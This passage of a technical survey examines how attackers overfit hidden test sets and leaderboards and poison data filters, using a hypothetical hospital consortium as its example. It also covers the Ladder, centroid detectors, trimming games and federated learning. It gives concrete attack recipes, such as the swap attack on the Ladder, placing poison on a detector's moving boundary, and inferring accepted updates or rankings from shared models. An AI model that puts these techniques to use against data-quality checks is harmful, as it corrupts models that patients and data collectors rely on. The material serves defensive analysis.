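Since a good step size is hard to choose in advance, they also offer a version that sets it automatically. This version reports a new error only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s measures how much the new submission's mistakes differ from those of the previous best. They tested it twice.

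The first test used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public, and an attacker who combined random lists of guesses by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard reported an error much lower than one half for the combined list, while its error on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about one half. For the Ladder, Blum and Hardt changed the attack to use only the lists that improved the best score. The Ladder's result was within the range that chance alone would produce. Each improvement makes the next one less likely, so the attacker had few useful lists to combine.

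The second test used 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 3,600 public labels and 8,400 private ones. Recalculating the leaderboard with the Ladder hardly changed it. In the final ranking, the only change among the top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped. This competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the test showed that the Ladder does very little harm to honest teams, but not how well it protects a leaderboard.

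Zheng later found an attack on the version without a fixed step size. The attacker submits a list that is half zeros and half ones, then swaps one 0 with one 1 in each new submission. If both changes are right, the error falls by 2/n. The new list differs from the old one in only two places, so s is tiny and the required improvement is about 1.4/n. The leaderboard therefore reports the gain, and the attacker keeps the swap. A fixed step size stops this attack because it doesn't shrink when submissions are nearly identical.

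Small hidden test sets, which are common in medicine, are a further problem. Chaibub Neto and colleagues showed that an attacker could badly overfit a Ladder leaderboard by building a model one variable at a time, keeping whichever variable last improved the score. In a simulation with about 40 hidden patients and no real pattern in the data, ten rounds of this reduced the reported error to about 0.4, although the true error was close to 1. Adding noise to the reported scores helped, but the researchers still recommend limiting submissions or checking for repeated ones, because an attacker could average out the noise, as with a randomised cut-off.

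### Why about n² adaptive questions are too many

The Ladder's guarantee seems at first to contradict a result in cryptography. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) considers an analyst who asks what fraction of a population has some property, and a program that must answer using only n sampled records. It proves that no efficient program can accurately answer more than about n³ questions if the analyst chooses each one based on earlier answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about n², which is nearly the best possible result because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that can answer about n² questions. With 1,000 hidden records, n² is a million questions, ignoring constant factors.

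The proofs use a technique for tracing pirated films. A studio can put a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, and a pirate who mixes several copies will still leave traces of the originals. In the proofs, each question assigns a mark, yes or no, to every possible record. The program can read only the marks on the records it holds, because encryption hides the others. Its answers must reflect those marks to be accurate, and over many questions they come to match the marks of particular records. The analyst identifies these records one at a time, leaving each out of later questions. After identifying nearly all the records in the sample, the analyst can easily find a question whose answer on the sample is wrong.

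Answering so many questions accurately also destroys privacy, because the analyst recovers almost the whole hidden dataset. Steinke and Ullman describe a sharp threshold at about n² questions. A program can be both accurate and differentially private below it, but an efficient program that stays accurate above it reveals essentially everything.

The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes, and that each record has enough attributes. If the number of attributes is as large as n², even unlimited computing power doesn't help. Hardt and Ullman give the example of genetic studies, which often have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

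Blum and Hardt's Ladder avoids the problem by guaranteeing only that the leaderboard always shows roughly the true error of the best submission so far, rather than an accurate answer about every submission. A submission that isn't clearly better gets no new answer, so the analyst can't collect the million accurate answers that the attack needs. A later section covers adding noise to answers about a threshold, which also allows the hidden data to be used for more queries.

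A filter can't copy this directly, because a competitor mainly wants to know the best score so far, while a hospital wants to know whether the batch it has just sent is usable. Repeating last month's result wouldn't tell the hospital that its blood-sugar values were in the wrong unit.

### Several accounts

The simplest form of the Ladder keeps a separate best score for each team, so its guarantee depends on each team having only one account. Zheng extended the theory to an attacker with M accounts. Each account can have its own series of improvements, so the attacker can collect up to M times as much information, and the error limit becomes of order

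(M log(k)/n)^(1/3).

The limit grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. If all 20 hospitals in the consortium worked together, their limit would be about 2.7 times that of a single hospital. This is only an upper limit, and Zheng hadn't found an attack that reaches it.

In the extreme case, which doesn't depend on the formula, the attacker opens a new account for every submission. The Ladder reports the score of each account's first submission, so it reports every score, exactly as an ordinary leaderboard does. The attacker would then need only 1,000 accounts to raise a score from 0.5 to about 0.8.

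Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter form that keeps one running score for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team. The algorithm compares a new submission with the scores already there, so a team can't reset the comparison by opening a new account. This is safer, but it makes one team's feedback depend on other teams' earlier success.

A consortium has an advantage over Kaggle because it can check that each contributor is a real hospital. It would still have to decide what counts as one contributor. A company that registers each of its twelve hospitals would receive twelve times as many verdicts as an independent hospital. Enforcing the decision is a separate technical problem, since the operator of an enclave may be able to reset its count of verdicts.

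Even with one account per team, the Ladder needs a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng estimates that an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 labels and an error of 0.01 takes about a million. An organiser with a million labelled records might prefer to use them for training.

### How much competitors overfit in practice

These limits describe the worst case, and ordinary competitors overfit far less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Teams received no feedback from the private labels, so a public score well above the private one would suggest overfitting.

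The competitions showed very little overfitting. Among the 34 scored by simple accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within about two points in all but five, and it was roughly as likely to be negative as positive. The largest competition received 35,247 submissions and had 249,344 public labels. A single attacker who used all those submissions for a majority vote on random lists of labels could have gained about 12 points on the public score, but the actual public and private scores agreed closely even among the best tenth of submissions.

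The five exceptions had other explanations. In one, the organisers hadn't split the labels randomly. The rest had very small test sets or data from very few people, including one with about 4,000 test records from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test records to protect against overfitting. They also doubt whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable.

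That doubt is reasonable for honest competitors, but their behaviour explains much of the result. Hardt and Recht point out that competitors use similar methods and so tend to make mistakes on the same records, which leaves far fewer possible outcomes than the counting argument allows. Researchers also tend to care only whether a model clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt remark that people who use a test set this way are in effect running the Ladder themselves. A poisoner has no reason to use the same methods as others or to ignore small improvements. Kaggle's competitors also had limited submissions and knew that the private labels would decide the prize, so they had little to gain from an inflated public score.

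The evidence from automated searches is less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that try many settings for a model and compare them by measured performance. About 40% of the runs showed at least some overtuning, the overfitting that such a search can cause, even though the programs weren't designed to cheat. The rate varied with the kind of model.

Commercial incentives can worsen this problem. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They identified 27 versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

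To see how much this could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap, so chance could easily explain the difference. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company could gain four places by publishing the higher score instead of the lower one. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true score on average. Meta's 27 versions presumably differed in quality, so the company could also have chosen a better model.

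Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The simulated gains are harder to rely on because the paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

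The companies gained by making several attempts on Chatbot Arena and discarding the worse results. This differs from the overfitting that Zheng studied, because Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of hidden labels. If a filter adds noise to its verdicts, a hospital could similarly resubmit a borderline batch until it passes. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every result permanently and limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. A consortium could likewise treat a rejection as final unless the hospital changes the batch substantially.

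### When the submission is training data

A hospital that submits training data has much less control over the scored predictions than a competitor who submits them directly. The competitor sees every test record except its label and chooses a prediction for each. The hospital can't see the validation patients, and it affects the model's predictions for them only indirectly. It can't write a batch that makes the model guess at random for each patient, so the majority vote can't be applied directly. An attacker might instead send many small random batches and combine those that pass, but none of these experiments tested that. The filter would also have to retrain the model, at least partly, for each verdict, so a thousand attempts would take a lot of computation.

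A hospital can still learn about a patient whose details it already knows. Suppose it suspects that a man is in a validation set of 1,000 patients. It sends enough records resembling his, all labelled as ill, to change the model's prediction for him from healthy to ill. With all other predictions unchanged, the model's accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points if his hidden label is ill and falls by the same amount if it is healthy. In practice, the batch would probably change predictions for other patients too, and random variation in training could hide such a small change in accuracy. An accept-or-reject verdict would reveal the change only if the accuracy happened to be right at the cut-off.

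The counting argument still applies, but k now has to include the verdicts given to every hospital. A competition scores each submission separately, whereas the consortium trains one model on all the accepted batches, so every verdict helps determine that model's training data. Twenty hospitals that each send six monthly batches receive 120 verdicts. The 95% limit on the gap between the final model's measured and true accuracy is then 21 points with 1,000 validation patients and about 7 with 10,000. The limit is the same even if every hospital is honest and ignores the verdicts, because the filter itself uses the validation patients to choose the training data.

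The consortium could borrow the Ladder's main idea and accept a batch only if it raises the model's accuracy by at least one point. The filter could then accept only a few dozen batches, so its verdicts would carry little information. But once the model has learned from tens of thousands of patients, another few hundred good records may improve it by much less than a point, so the filter would turn away most of the honest data.

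Making rejections rare would work better. Suppose the consortium stops accepting data from a hospital after its fifth rejection. Up to 100 verdicts can then form only about 79 million different sequences, which convey as much information as about 26 yes-or-no answers instead of 100. If that hospital is the only one whose data depends on the verdicts, the limit for 1,000 validation patients falls from 19 points to about 10. The rule would be hard on a careless hospital, but it might also make staff check their units before sending data.

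An accurate score isn't enough to keep poison out. The Ladder and Kaggle's private labels both help ensure that a model that seems accurate really is, but a model with a backdoor would still pass a test on any number of ordinary patients. A second validation set that never produces verdicts could reveal a general loss of accuracy that the first didn't, but it wouldn't reveal the backdoor either.

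Accepted training data also affects how a filter evaluates later submissions, because it becomes part of the model that the filter uses. On Kaggle, by contrast, the hidden labels stay the same no matter how many lists of predictions a team submits.

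## Detectors that update themselves on the data they accept

Hospital data changes over time, for example when laboratories buy new machines or a flu season shifts many blood values. A filter with a fixed definition of normal data would reject more and more honest records, so a filter that runs for months usually updates its definition from the data it has accepted. A hostile hospital can send a series of acceptable records that gradually shift this definition, until the filter accepts a record it would have rejected at the start.

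Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far this attack can go against a simple detector. The detector stores the mean of its records, c, and a radius, r. It accepts a new point x if x is within distance r of c, and then recalculates the mean. The radius is fixed because attackers could also poison a radius that adjusted itself. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and, at all times, the current mean.

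### How accepted records move the boundary

Suppose the detector checks platelet counts and holds 1,000 records with a mean of 250,000. With a radius of 120,000, it accepts counts from 130,000 to 370,000. A hostile hospital submits 370,000, the highest count that passes. If the detector adds this record to its data, the mean and the upper edge both rise by about 120. The hospital's next record can be about 370,120, which moves the edge again.

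Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker gains most from each point by placing it exactly on the edge, in the direction of its target. How quickly the mean moves depends on whether the detector forgets old records. If it keeps all n original records and everything it accepts later, attack point number k moves the mean by 1/(n + k) radii. After i attack points, the total movement in radii is

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

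Each point the attacker adds moves the mean less than the one before, because the detector's memory keeps growing. If the detector starts with n points, moving the mean by D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) more. For n = 1,000 and D = 3, this bound is 19,086 points, and the exact number is about 19,095. By then, 95% of the points in the detector's memory would be the attacker's.

A detector that keeps every record also adapts slowly to legitimate changes in the data, so Kloft and Laskov mainly study detectors that hold a fixed number of records, n, and replace an old record with each new one. The simplest rule removes a copy of the current mean. Each attack point then moves the mean by 1/n radii, so i points move it by i/n radii. With n = 1,000, moving it three radii takes only 3,000 points. Removing a record at random gives the same result on average.

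A consortium might naturally choose to remove the oldest record each time it accepts a new one. The same attack is faster under this rule than under the simplest one, though Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. The first records removed are honest ones that lie behind the moving mean, so each replacement moves the mean by more than 1/n. Following the attack step by step gives about 1,700 points to move the mean three radii.

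Another rule tested removes the record most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations with 100 initial data points, the mean still moved at a steady rate, and with many variables it moved faster than under the simplest rule. On real web traffic, with 250 initial data points, the attacker needed to replace between 2% and 35% of them, depending on which attack the detector was meant to accept.

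### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

These figures assume that nobody else sends data during the attack. In a second model, Kloft and Laskov let the attacker supply a share ν of the new points, while honest contributors supply the rest. Honest points lie around the original mean on average, so they pull the detector back. If the mean has moved D radii, the expected change at the next point is

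ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n.

The two terms cancel when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the attacker can't expect to push the mean any further, however long the attack lasts. This limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the data, 0.25 radii for one with 20%, and one radius for one with half. Moving the mean by three radii would take 75% of the data.

One of the 20 hospitals supplies 5% of the data, so it could raise the mean platelet count by about 6,300, compared with 6,000 if the cut-off were fixed at 370,000. The updating therefore adds very little to what a single hospital can do. It matters much more for a large group of hospitals, because an attacker with half the data could move the mean twice as far as with a fixed cut-off.

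A centre's share of the relevant data may be much larger than 5% if the filter keeps a separate mean for each diagnosis. A specialist centre that treats 60% of the patients with a rare disease could move the mean for that disease by 1.5 radii.

Kloft and Laskov tested the limit on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They used 2,950 ordinary requests from the recording and generated 69 attack requests from 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the detector's boundary. According to the formula, the attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit.

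Simulations agreed closely with these predictions. For the most distant exploit, the predicted share was 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The 2012 revision adds a test of the closest exploit, for which the predicted share was 5.5%. That attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

If the consortium's data behaved like this traffic, a single hospital would narrowly fail with every exploit. Two hospitals together could succeed with five of the 20, and four could succeed with all of them. But medical records may be distributed very differently, and the theory assumes that honest data doesn't drift during the attack, although drift is the reason for updating the detector.

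*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applies a similar idea to other learning algorithms. It also assumes that the attacker supplies a fixed share of a data stream and can watch the model as it learns. Its guarantees hold for any such attacker, provided that each poisoned point comes from a specified set. There is less evidence from actual detectors. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), researchers have studied poisoned training data for industrial detectors much less than attempts to evade detectors that are already trained.

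### What a cap on rejections does

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) depends on the detector accepting every honest point. In reality, a detector that has moved towards high counts starts to reject honest low ones, which are the points that would have pulled it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap, α, on the share of honest points that the detector may reject. If it rejects more, the operator restores an earlier safe version and temporarily stops the updates. The expected movement then stays below

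(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For an attacker with 5% of the data, a cap of 0.5% gives a limit of 0.058 radii, slightly above the 0.053 that applies when no honest point is rejected. In experiments on web traffic, 0.5% was high enough not to disrupt normal operation.

The platelet filter described earlier rejects about 4% of honest records even without an attack, so its cap would have to be higher. A cap of 5% would roughly double the limit, to 0.108 radii. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that all honest points lie inside the radius at the start.

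The cap also requires the operator to know which rejected points were honest. Kloft and Laskov measured this on 500 ordinary requests they had set aside. A consortium could do the same inside the enclave with records from trusted hospitals, without telling contributors the result. But an attacker who wanted to disrupt the consortium could trigger the cap to stop the updates.

This cap differs from a limit on how many rejections one hospital may receive. A hospital that knows the detector's boundary can carry out the whole attack without a rejection, because each record is acceptable when the hospital sends it. The rule from the leaderboard example, which excludes a hospital after its fifth rejection, would therefore never apply. That rule would make the boundary harder to find, but the hospital could allow for error by placing each point at 95% of the distance to the boundary. It would then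 need about 3,160 points instead of 3,000.

A submission budget therefore has to count both accepted and rejected records, and limit each hospital's share of the recent data as well as its total. A hospital allowed 5,000 records could send 3,000 of them during a quiet month and supply nearly everything the detector learned from. If the filter held each hospital to 5% of every update, the limit of 0.053 radii would apply however long the attack lasted.

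### Trimming as a repeated game

The centroid detector follows the same rule whatever the attacker does, but a collector could change its cut-off in response to the data it receives. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, model this as a game in which a collector gathers data in rounds and trims all values above some percentile. The attacker knows where the collector trimmed in the previous round and chooses where to place its poison in the next.

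Poison that survives trimming gives the attacker a gain and costs the collector the same amount. The collector also loses accuracy whenever it trims honest data. Extreme poison does more damage than mild poison, and heavy trimming costs more accuracy than light trimming. The following payoffs are invented, but they have the order that the model requires:

| | Attacker sends mild poison | Attacker sends extreme poison |
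|---|---|---|
| Collector trims lightly | Collector −3, attacker 2 | Collector −11, attacker 10 |
| Collector trims heavily | Collector −8, attacker 0 | Collector −8, attacker 0 |

If the attacker and the collector play only once, the attacker has no reason to hold back, so the collector trims heavily. The collector's payoff is −8 and the attacker's is 0. Both would be better off with mild poison and light trimming, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

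Repeating the game lets the collector punish an attacker that becomes too aggressive. Fu, Ye and colleagues propose two strategies:

- Tit-for-tat trims lightly until the measured quality of a round falls too low, then trims heavily in every later round. Despite its name, it never forgives.
- Elastic adjusts the next cut-off in proportion to where the attacker placed its poison in the last round, so a punishment can fade.

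Measured quality varies by chance, so under Tit-for-tat the collector has to leave some margin to avoid punishing restraint by mistake. Let g be the gain per round from cooperation and δ the part of it given up to provide this margin. An attacker that holds back receives g − δ each round. One that cheats receives g until the collector notices, and it escapes notice in each round with probability p. Both sides value the next round at a fraction d of the present one. Over the whole game, restraint is worth (g − δ)/(1 − d) and cheating is worth g/(1 − dp). The attacker therefore holds back if

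δ < g(d − dp)/(1 − dp).

With d = 0.9 and a 50% chance of noticing cheating, the collector can give up as much as 82% of the gain before cheating becomes worthwhile for the attacker. If that chance drops to 1%, the figure falls to 8%, and if it is zero, the attacker always cheats.

The argument works only if the game has no known end. In the final round the attacker has no future punishment to fear, so it cheats. The collector knows this, so it has no reason to be lenient in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. A consortium that collects six monthly batches and then trains its model has this problem. The collector's leniency would also make little sense if the attacker wanted to plant a backdoor, since a small amount of poison might be enough.

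In tests on three standard datasets, the strategies worked best when 20% to 50% of the data was poisoned. When 1% or less was poisoned, not trimming gave the best results, because trimming removed more useful data than poison. One hospital's 5% is at the lower end of a middle range where the harms and benefits were close.

Tit-for-tat and Elastic improved accuracy only slightly, even with a lot of poison. On a dataset of 600 records, a classifier trained on clean data was 96.8% accurate. At an attack ratio of 0.4, accuracy was 95.5% with no defence, 96.1% with Tit-for-tat, and 95.6% and 95.7% with the two versions of Elastic. Trimming at a fixed cut-off did worse than no defence.

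Some of the other results are hard to interpret. In a test with an attack ratio of 0.2, an attacker that always placed its poison at the 90th percentile supplied 22.7% of the remaining data under both strategies. An attacker that always chose the 99th percentile supplied 18.2% under Tit-for-tat and 14.4% under Elastic. Fu, Ye and colleagues describe the second attacker as following the equilibrium and conclude that it does better, but these figures don't show that. They also report that the stronger version of Elastic has a lower cost per round, but their update rules imply the opposite, so two columns of the table are probably swapped.

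Recent game-theoretic models of collectors and attackers tend to assume a less patient attacker. In *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026), the collector publishes its acceptance threshold in advance, which must be loose enough that honest reports always pass. An attacker gains nothing if its data is rejected. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) and *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) consider a collector that doesn't know what the attacker wants and sets a new threshold each round. In both, the attacker considers only the current round.

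*VISTA* (2026) makes the same assumption for a collector that changes its threshold as a model trains. It does not study attackers that push steadily in one direction, leaving them to future work. The attack on the centroid detector works this way, so these newer games don't yet show how a collector should respond to it.

### Punishing suspected manipulation

Punishment is fair only if the collector can tell manipulation from honest variation. Suppose a consortium of 20 hospitals uses Tit-for-tat separately for each one, and an honest batch has a 1% chance of looking suspicious. Over six batches, an honest hospital has about a 6% chance of triggering permanent heavy trimming, so the consortium should expect to punish about one hospital by mistake. If one alarm led to heavy trimming for everyone, 20 honest hospitals would have a 70% chance of triggering it. Elastic avoids permanent punishment,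 but it still trims honest data after a false alarm.

These calculations assume that all honest hospitals are equally likely to look suspicious, but those with unusual patients are much more likely to. Suppose the earlier platelet filter, with a median of 250,000 and a spread of 40,000, penalises a suspicious hospital by accepting only counts within two spreads of the median instead of three. If counts follow a bell curve, an ordinary hospital's rejections would rise from 4% to 18%. At a cancer centre with the same variation but an average count of 150,000, they would rise from 37% to 63%. A poisoner that supplied 5% of the data could still raise the average by about 3,950, only about a third less than the 5,950 possible before.

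Fu, Ye and colleagues found a similar problem when they grouped credit-card records. The clean data contained two isolated points, which they took to represent fraudulent and premium customers, and a group of five. All three strategies lost one of the isolated points. Heavy trimming is especially likely to remove rare cases, and in medicine these may be the patients whose data is most important for training a shared model. In another test, on taxi pick-up times, trimming also removed more honest values when users had added more noise to protect their privacy.

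An alarm for sudden changes wouldn't reliably identify poisoned samples either. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested such an alarm on models that keep learning from network data. None of the alarms coincided with a poisoned sample when the attacker changed the labels, and a few did when the attacker added noise to the data. In one noise test, with a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample in an undefended model, and one of two did in a model trained to resist attacks.

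Limiting each hospital's share of every filter update seems safer than punishment because the consortium doesn't have to decide who is hostile. If the filter keeps a separate mean for each diagnosis, the limit should also apply per diagnosis. This is a problem for rare diseases, since the specialist centre with 60% of the patients could no longer contribute all their records at once. The consortium could add the centre's remaining records to the training set without using them to update the filter. The filter's mean would then be safer, but the model would still learn from whatever those records contained.

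## Federated learning, where the shared model shows what was accepted

A consortium could keep its verdicts secret from a hostile hospital, but this helps only if the hospital has no other way to find out which of its batches passed. A shared model changes when it learns from new data, so a hospital that sees the model before and after may be able to tell what the filter accepted. The evidence for this comes from federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the records.

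In federated learning, each hospital keeps its own records. A central server sends out the current model. Each hospital trains a copy on its records and returns only an update, which lists the changes that training made to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and sends out the new version. Training takes many of these rounds. To reduce communication, the server often picks a random subset of the hospitals for each round.

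The server can filter updates much as an enclave filters batches, and it can reject one without telling anybody, but the participants still receive the next model. Suppose 20 hospitals send updates that count equally, and a hostile hospital's update raises one of the model's numbers by 0.2 while the others raise it by 0.01 on average. The number rises by 0.0195 if the server accepts the hostile update and by 0.01 if it doesn't. The hostile hospital has to guess what the others sent, and chance variation between rounds could hide the difference, but the hospital can compare many numbers over many rounds. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) showed that a hostile participant can estimate from the shared model alone whether the server accepted its earlier contribution.

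Because updates can reveal facts about the records behind them, many systems also use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the total. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes a version in which each participant adds a secret number to its update, and the secret numbers sum to zero. If three hospitals' updates are 4, 1 and 3 and their secret numbers are 7, −2 and −5, the server receives 11, −1 and −2, which still add up to 8. The real scheme does this for every number in the update, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

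A server that sees only totals can't compare one hospital's update with another's, so it can't use most filters. An enclave avoids this problem because its filter reads each batch. But the hospitals are outside the enclave and, like that server, see only a combined result.

### Ranking hospitals by the rounds they joined

Pejó and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, asked whether the combined result reveals whose data is bad. They define a dataset's quality as its share of correct labels. Their attacker follows the rules of the system, knows who took part in each round, and has a small set of representative test records. After each round, the attacker measures how much the model has improved.

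Three simple rules then add or subtract a point for everyone in the round, depending on whether the model improved and how that improvement compares with those in neighbouring rounds. The attacker ranks the participants by total score.

A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose 20 hospitals train a shared model for 100 rounds, with five picked at random each time, and one hospital's data has many wrong labels. Rounds that include this hospital fail to improve the model 60% of the time, and other rounds fail 20% of the time. Each hospital in a failed round loses a point. Each hospital takes part in about 25 rounds, so the bad one loses about 15 points. The others share only about a fifth of their rounds with it, so they lose about seven points each.

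Pejó and Biczók tested their rules on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs), with two kinds of neural network. They used 5, 25 or 100 participants, of whom 2, 5 or 10 took part in each round. This gave 12 combinations. The participants had similar data but different shares of wrong labels.

The researchers report that the scores recovered the order of the participants with reasonably high accuracy, which varied with the difficulty of the task and the kind of network. A method with access to individual updates did better, especially with many participants, but it didn't always get the order right either.

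In a separate test, all the labels were correct, but one participant sabotaged training by sending the opposite of its real update. With five participants, the saboteur's score was 23 to 27 points below the honest average, depending on the images and the network. With 100 participants, the gap was 1.4 to 5 points. A participant that sent an empty update was harder to detect. Among 25 participants, it scored up to 6.6 points below the others, but for one combination of images and network there was no gap.

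The size of the group explains much of this. When the server picks two of five participants each round, each one takes part in about 40 of 100 rounds and supplies half of the combined update in those rounds. When the server picks 10 of 100, each takes part in about 10 rounds and supplies a tenth of the update.

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) concludes that quality inference isn't accurate enough to detect misbehaviour, because it relies on the random selection of participants. In a consortium of 20 hospitals, every hospital would probably take part in every round, so they would all receive the same score and couldn't be ranked.

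### Solving for one hospital's contribution

Kerkouche and colleagues treat each round as an equation. If hospitals A and B together contribute 5, A and C contribute 7, and B and C contribute 4, then A contributes 4, B contributes 1 and C contributes 3. Real contributions vary from round to round, so the attacker needs many rounds and looks for the values that fit them best.

An update may contain millions of numbers, and small errors in all of them would add up. Kerkouche and colleagues therefore reduce each total to a few features that indicate one fact, such as whether a certain patient's record is in the training data. They find these features by training a detector on similar data of their own. Because secure aggregation only adds updates, the features of the total are the sum of the participants' features, and the attacker can solve for each participant's features separately.

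This leak is more serious than a ranking by quality, because the attacker may learn both that a patient's record is in the training data and which hospital supplied it. The attacker needs only the successive models, the list of participants in each round, and similar data to practice on. Nobody can detect the attack, because the attacker follows the protocol throughout.

Differential privacy could hide each hospital's whole dataset, but this takes far more noise than hiding one record. Both research teams warn that the noise lowers accuracy, and Kerkouche and colleagues add that a small group usually has too few participants to average it out.

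### Rejection rates before and after a hospital joins

Subtraction also works on published statistics. Suppose the consortium keeps individual verdicts secret but publishes its overall rejection rate to show the filter is working. By the end of March, the filter has rejected 6 of 200 batches, or 3%. A new hospital then joins and submits 30 batches. By the end of April, the filter has rejected 13 of 230, or about 5.7%.

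Anyone who reads both figures can work out that the filter rejected 7 of the new hospital's 30 batches, or 23%. This assumes that the earlier verdicts stand and that nobody else submitted anything in April. If the filter had updated its definition of normal data and rejected three of the old batches, only four of the seven rejected batches would be the new hospital's.

If two hospitals had joined in April, an outsider would learn only their combined number of rejections. But a hospital that knew its own number could subtract it from the total to find the other's.

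Rounding doesn't help much. If the consortium published only the number of batches and the rejection rate to the nearest whole percent, the rates would be 3% and 6%. A reader could still work out that the new hospital had seven, eight or nine rejections.

A high rejection rate may embarrass a hospital that keeps poor records. It can also suggest that a hospital's patients are unusual, like the cancer centre's patients with low platelet counts.

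Adding noise to the published count would protect the hospital but would probably make the figure useless. All 30 of its batches might pass or all might fail, so the noise has to hide a change of up to 30. With the standard method and an epsilon of 1, the noise would average about 30 in either direction, more than twice the 13 rejections in the count. Publishing one figure at the end of the project would be safer, because there would be no earlier figure to subtract.

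### Manipulating contribution scores

A consortium may also want to score each hospital's contribution, for example to divide the income from a commercial model. The simplest method, leave-one-out, compares the model's performance with and without that hospital. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average improvement in the model when that hospital joins, taken over every possible order in which the hospitals could join one at a time. Both methods score whole hospitals, and a later section covers methods that score single records.

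Pejó, Biczók and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tried to manipulate such scores in groups of five participants. They let the attacker use the validation set and see the other participants' updates before the server combined them, both of which are large advantages.

In the first attack, which needed the full validation set, a participant designed its update to raise its own score. On a dataset of census records, the participant's approximate Shapley score rose by an average of 76% to 160% in each of three rounds when the participants had similar data, and by 54% to 68% when their data differed. The results varied widely between repetitions.

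The attacker's update also improved the shared model, so Pejó and colleagues suggest that the update may even deserve the higher score. This is doubtful, because the attacker fitted it to the same records the server used to measure improvement, much as a competitor can overfit to a public leaderboard.

The second attack aimed to lower a rival's score, and it worked with only 1% to 3% of the validation set. It was most effective when the participants had different kinds of data, because the attacker could then harm one without affecting the rest as much. A specialist hospital would therefore be an easier target than an ordinary one. But the attacker's own score fell more than its target's in every case. Repeating the attack over many rounds made the shared model so much worse that simple monitoring would have detected the problem.

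Contribution scores can be misleading even when nobody cheats. Pejó and colleagues gave the five participants increasing amounts of label noise, from none for the first to fully random labels for the fifth. With ordinary averaging, the approximate Shapley scores were 0.203 for the first and 0.189 for the fifth, a difference well within the variation between runs. The fourth participant, whose labels each had a 75% chance of being randomised, got the highest score, 0.218.

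Another method, which checks whether each update points in the same direction as the combined one, ranked the participants correctly when the server used ordinary averaging. When the server instead used Krum, a defence against poisoning that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, the method scored the participant with random labels (0.212) above the one with clean labels (0.188). Such a defence can therefore distort the scores that a consortium uses to reward good data.

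### Scores under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation creates another problem for these scores, because each hospital has to calculate and report its own. A leave-one-out score requires subtracting one hospital's update from the total, and only that hospital knows its update. *Measuring Contributions in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Pejó, Biczók and Ács, 2021) recognises that participants might cheat and proposes verifiable computation, which lets others check that a program ran correctly, as a possible solution.

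*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczók and colleagues, 2026) proposes two new scores. One of them, Fair-Private, averages the leave-one-out result with the improvement a hospital's update makes on its own, then rescales the scores so they add up to the shared model's value. It still relies on each hospital to report honestly about itself.

The other score, Everybody-Else, uses only reports from the other hospitals. Let v measure the quality of a model, M₀ be the model at the start of the round, M the model at the end, and Uⱼ hospital j's update. Hospital j reports how well its update does alone, v(M₀ + Uⱼ), and how well the model does without it, v(M − Uⱼ). Before rescaling, hospital i's score in a group of N is

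Σ ([v(M) − v(M₀ + Uⱼ)] + [v(M − Uⱼ) − v(M₀)]) / (2(N − 1)²),

where the sum covers every hospital j except i. Each bracket measures what everyone other than j adds. Hospital i belongs to that group in every term, while each of the others is missing from one, so a more useful hospital gets a higher score.

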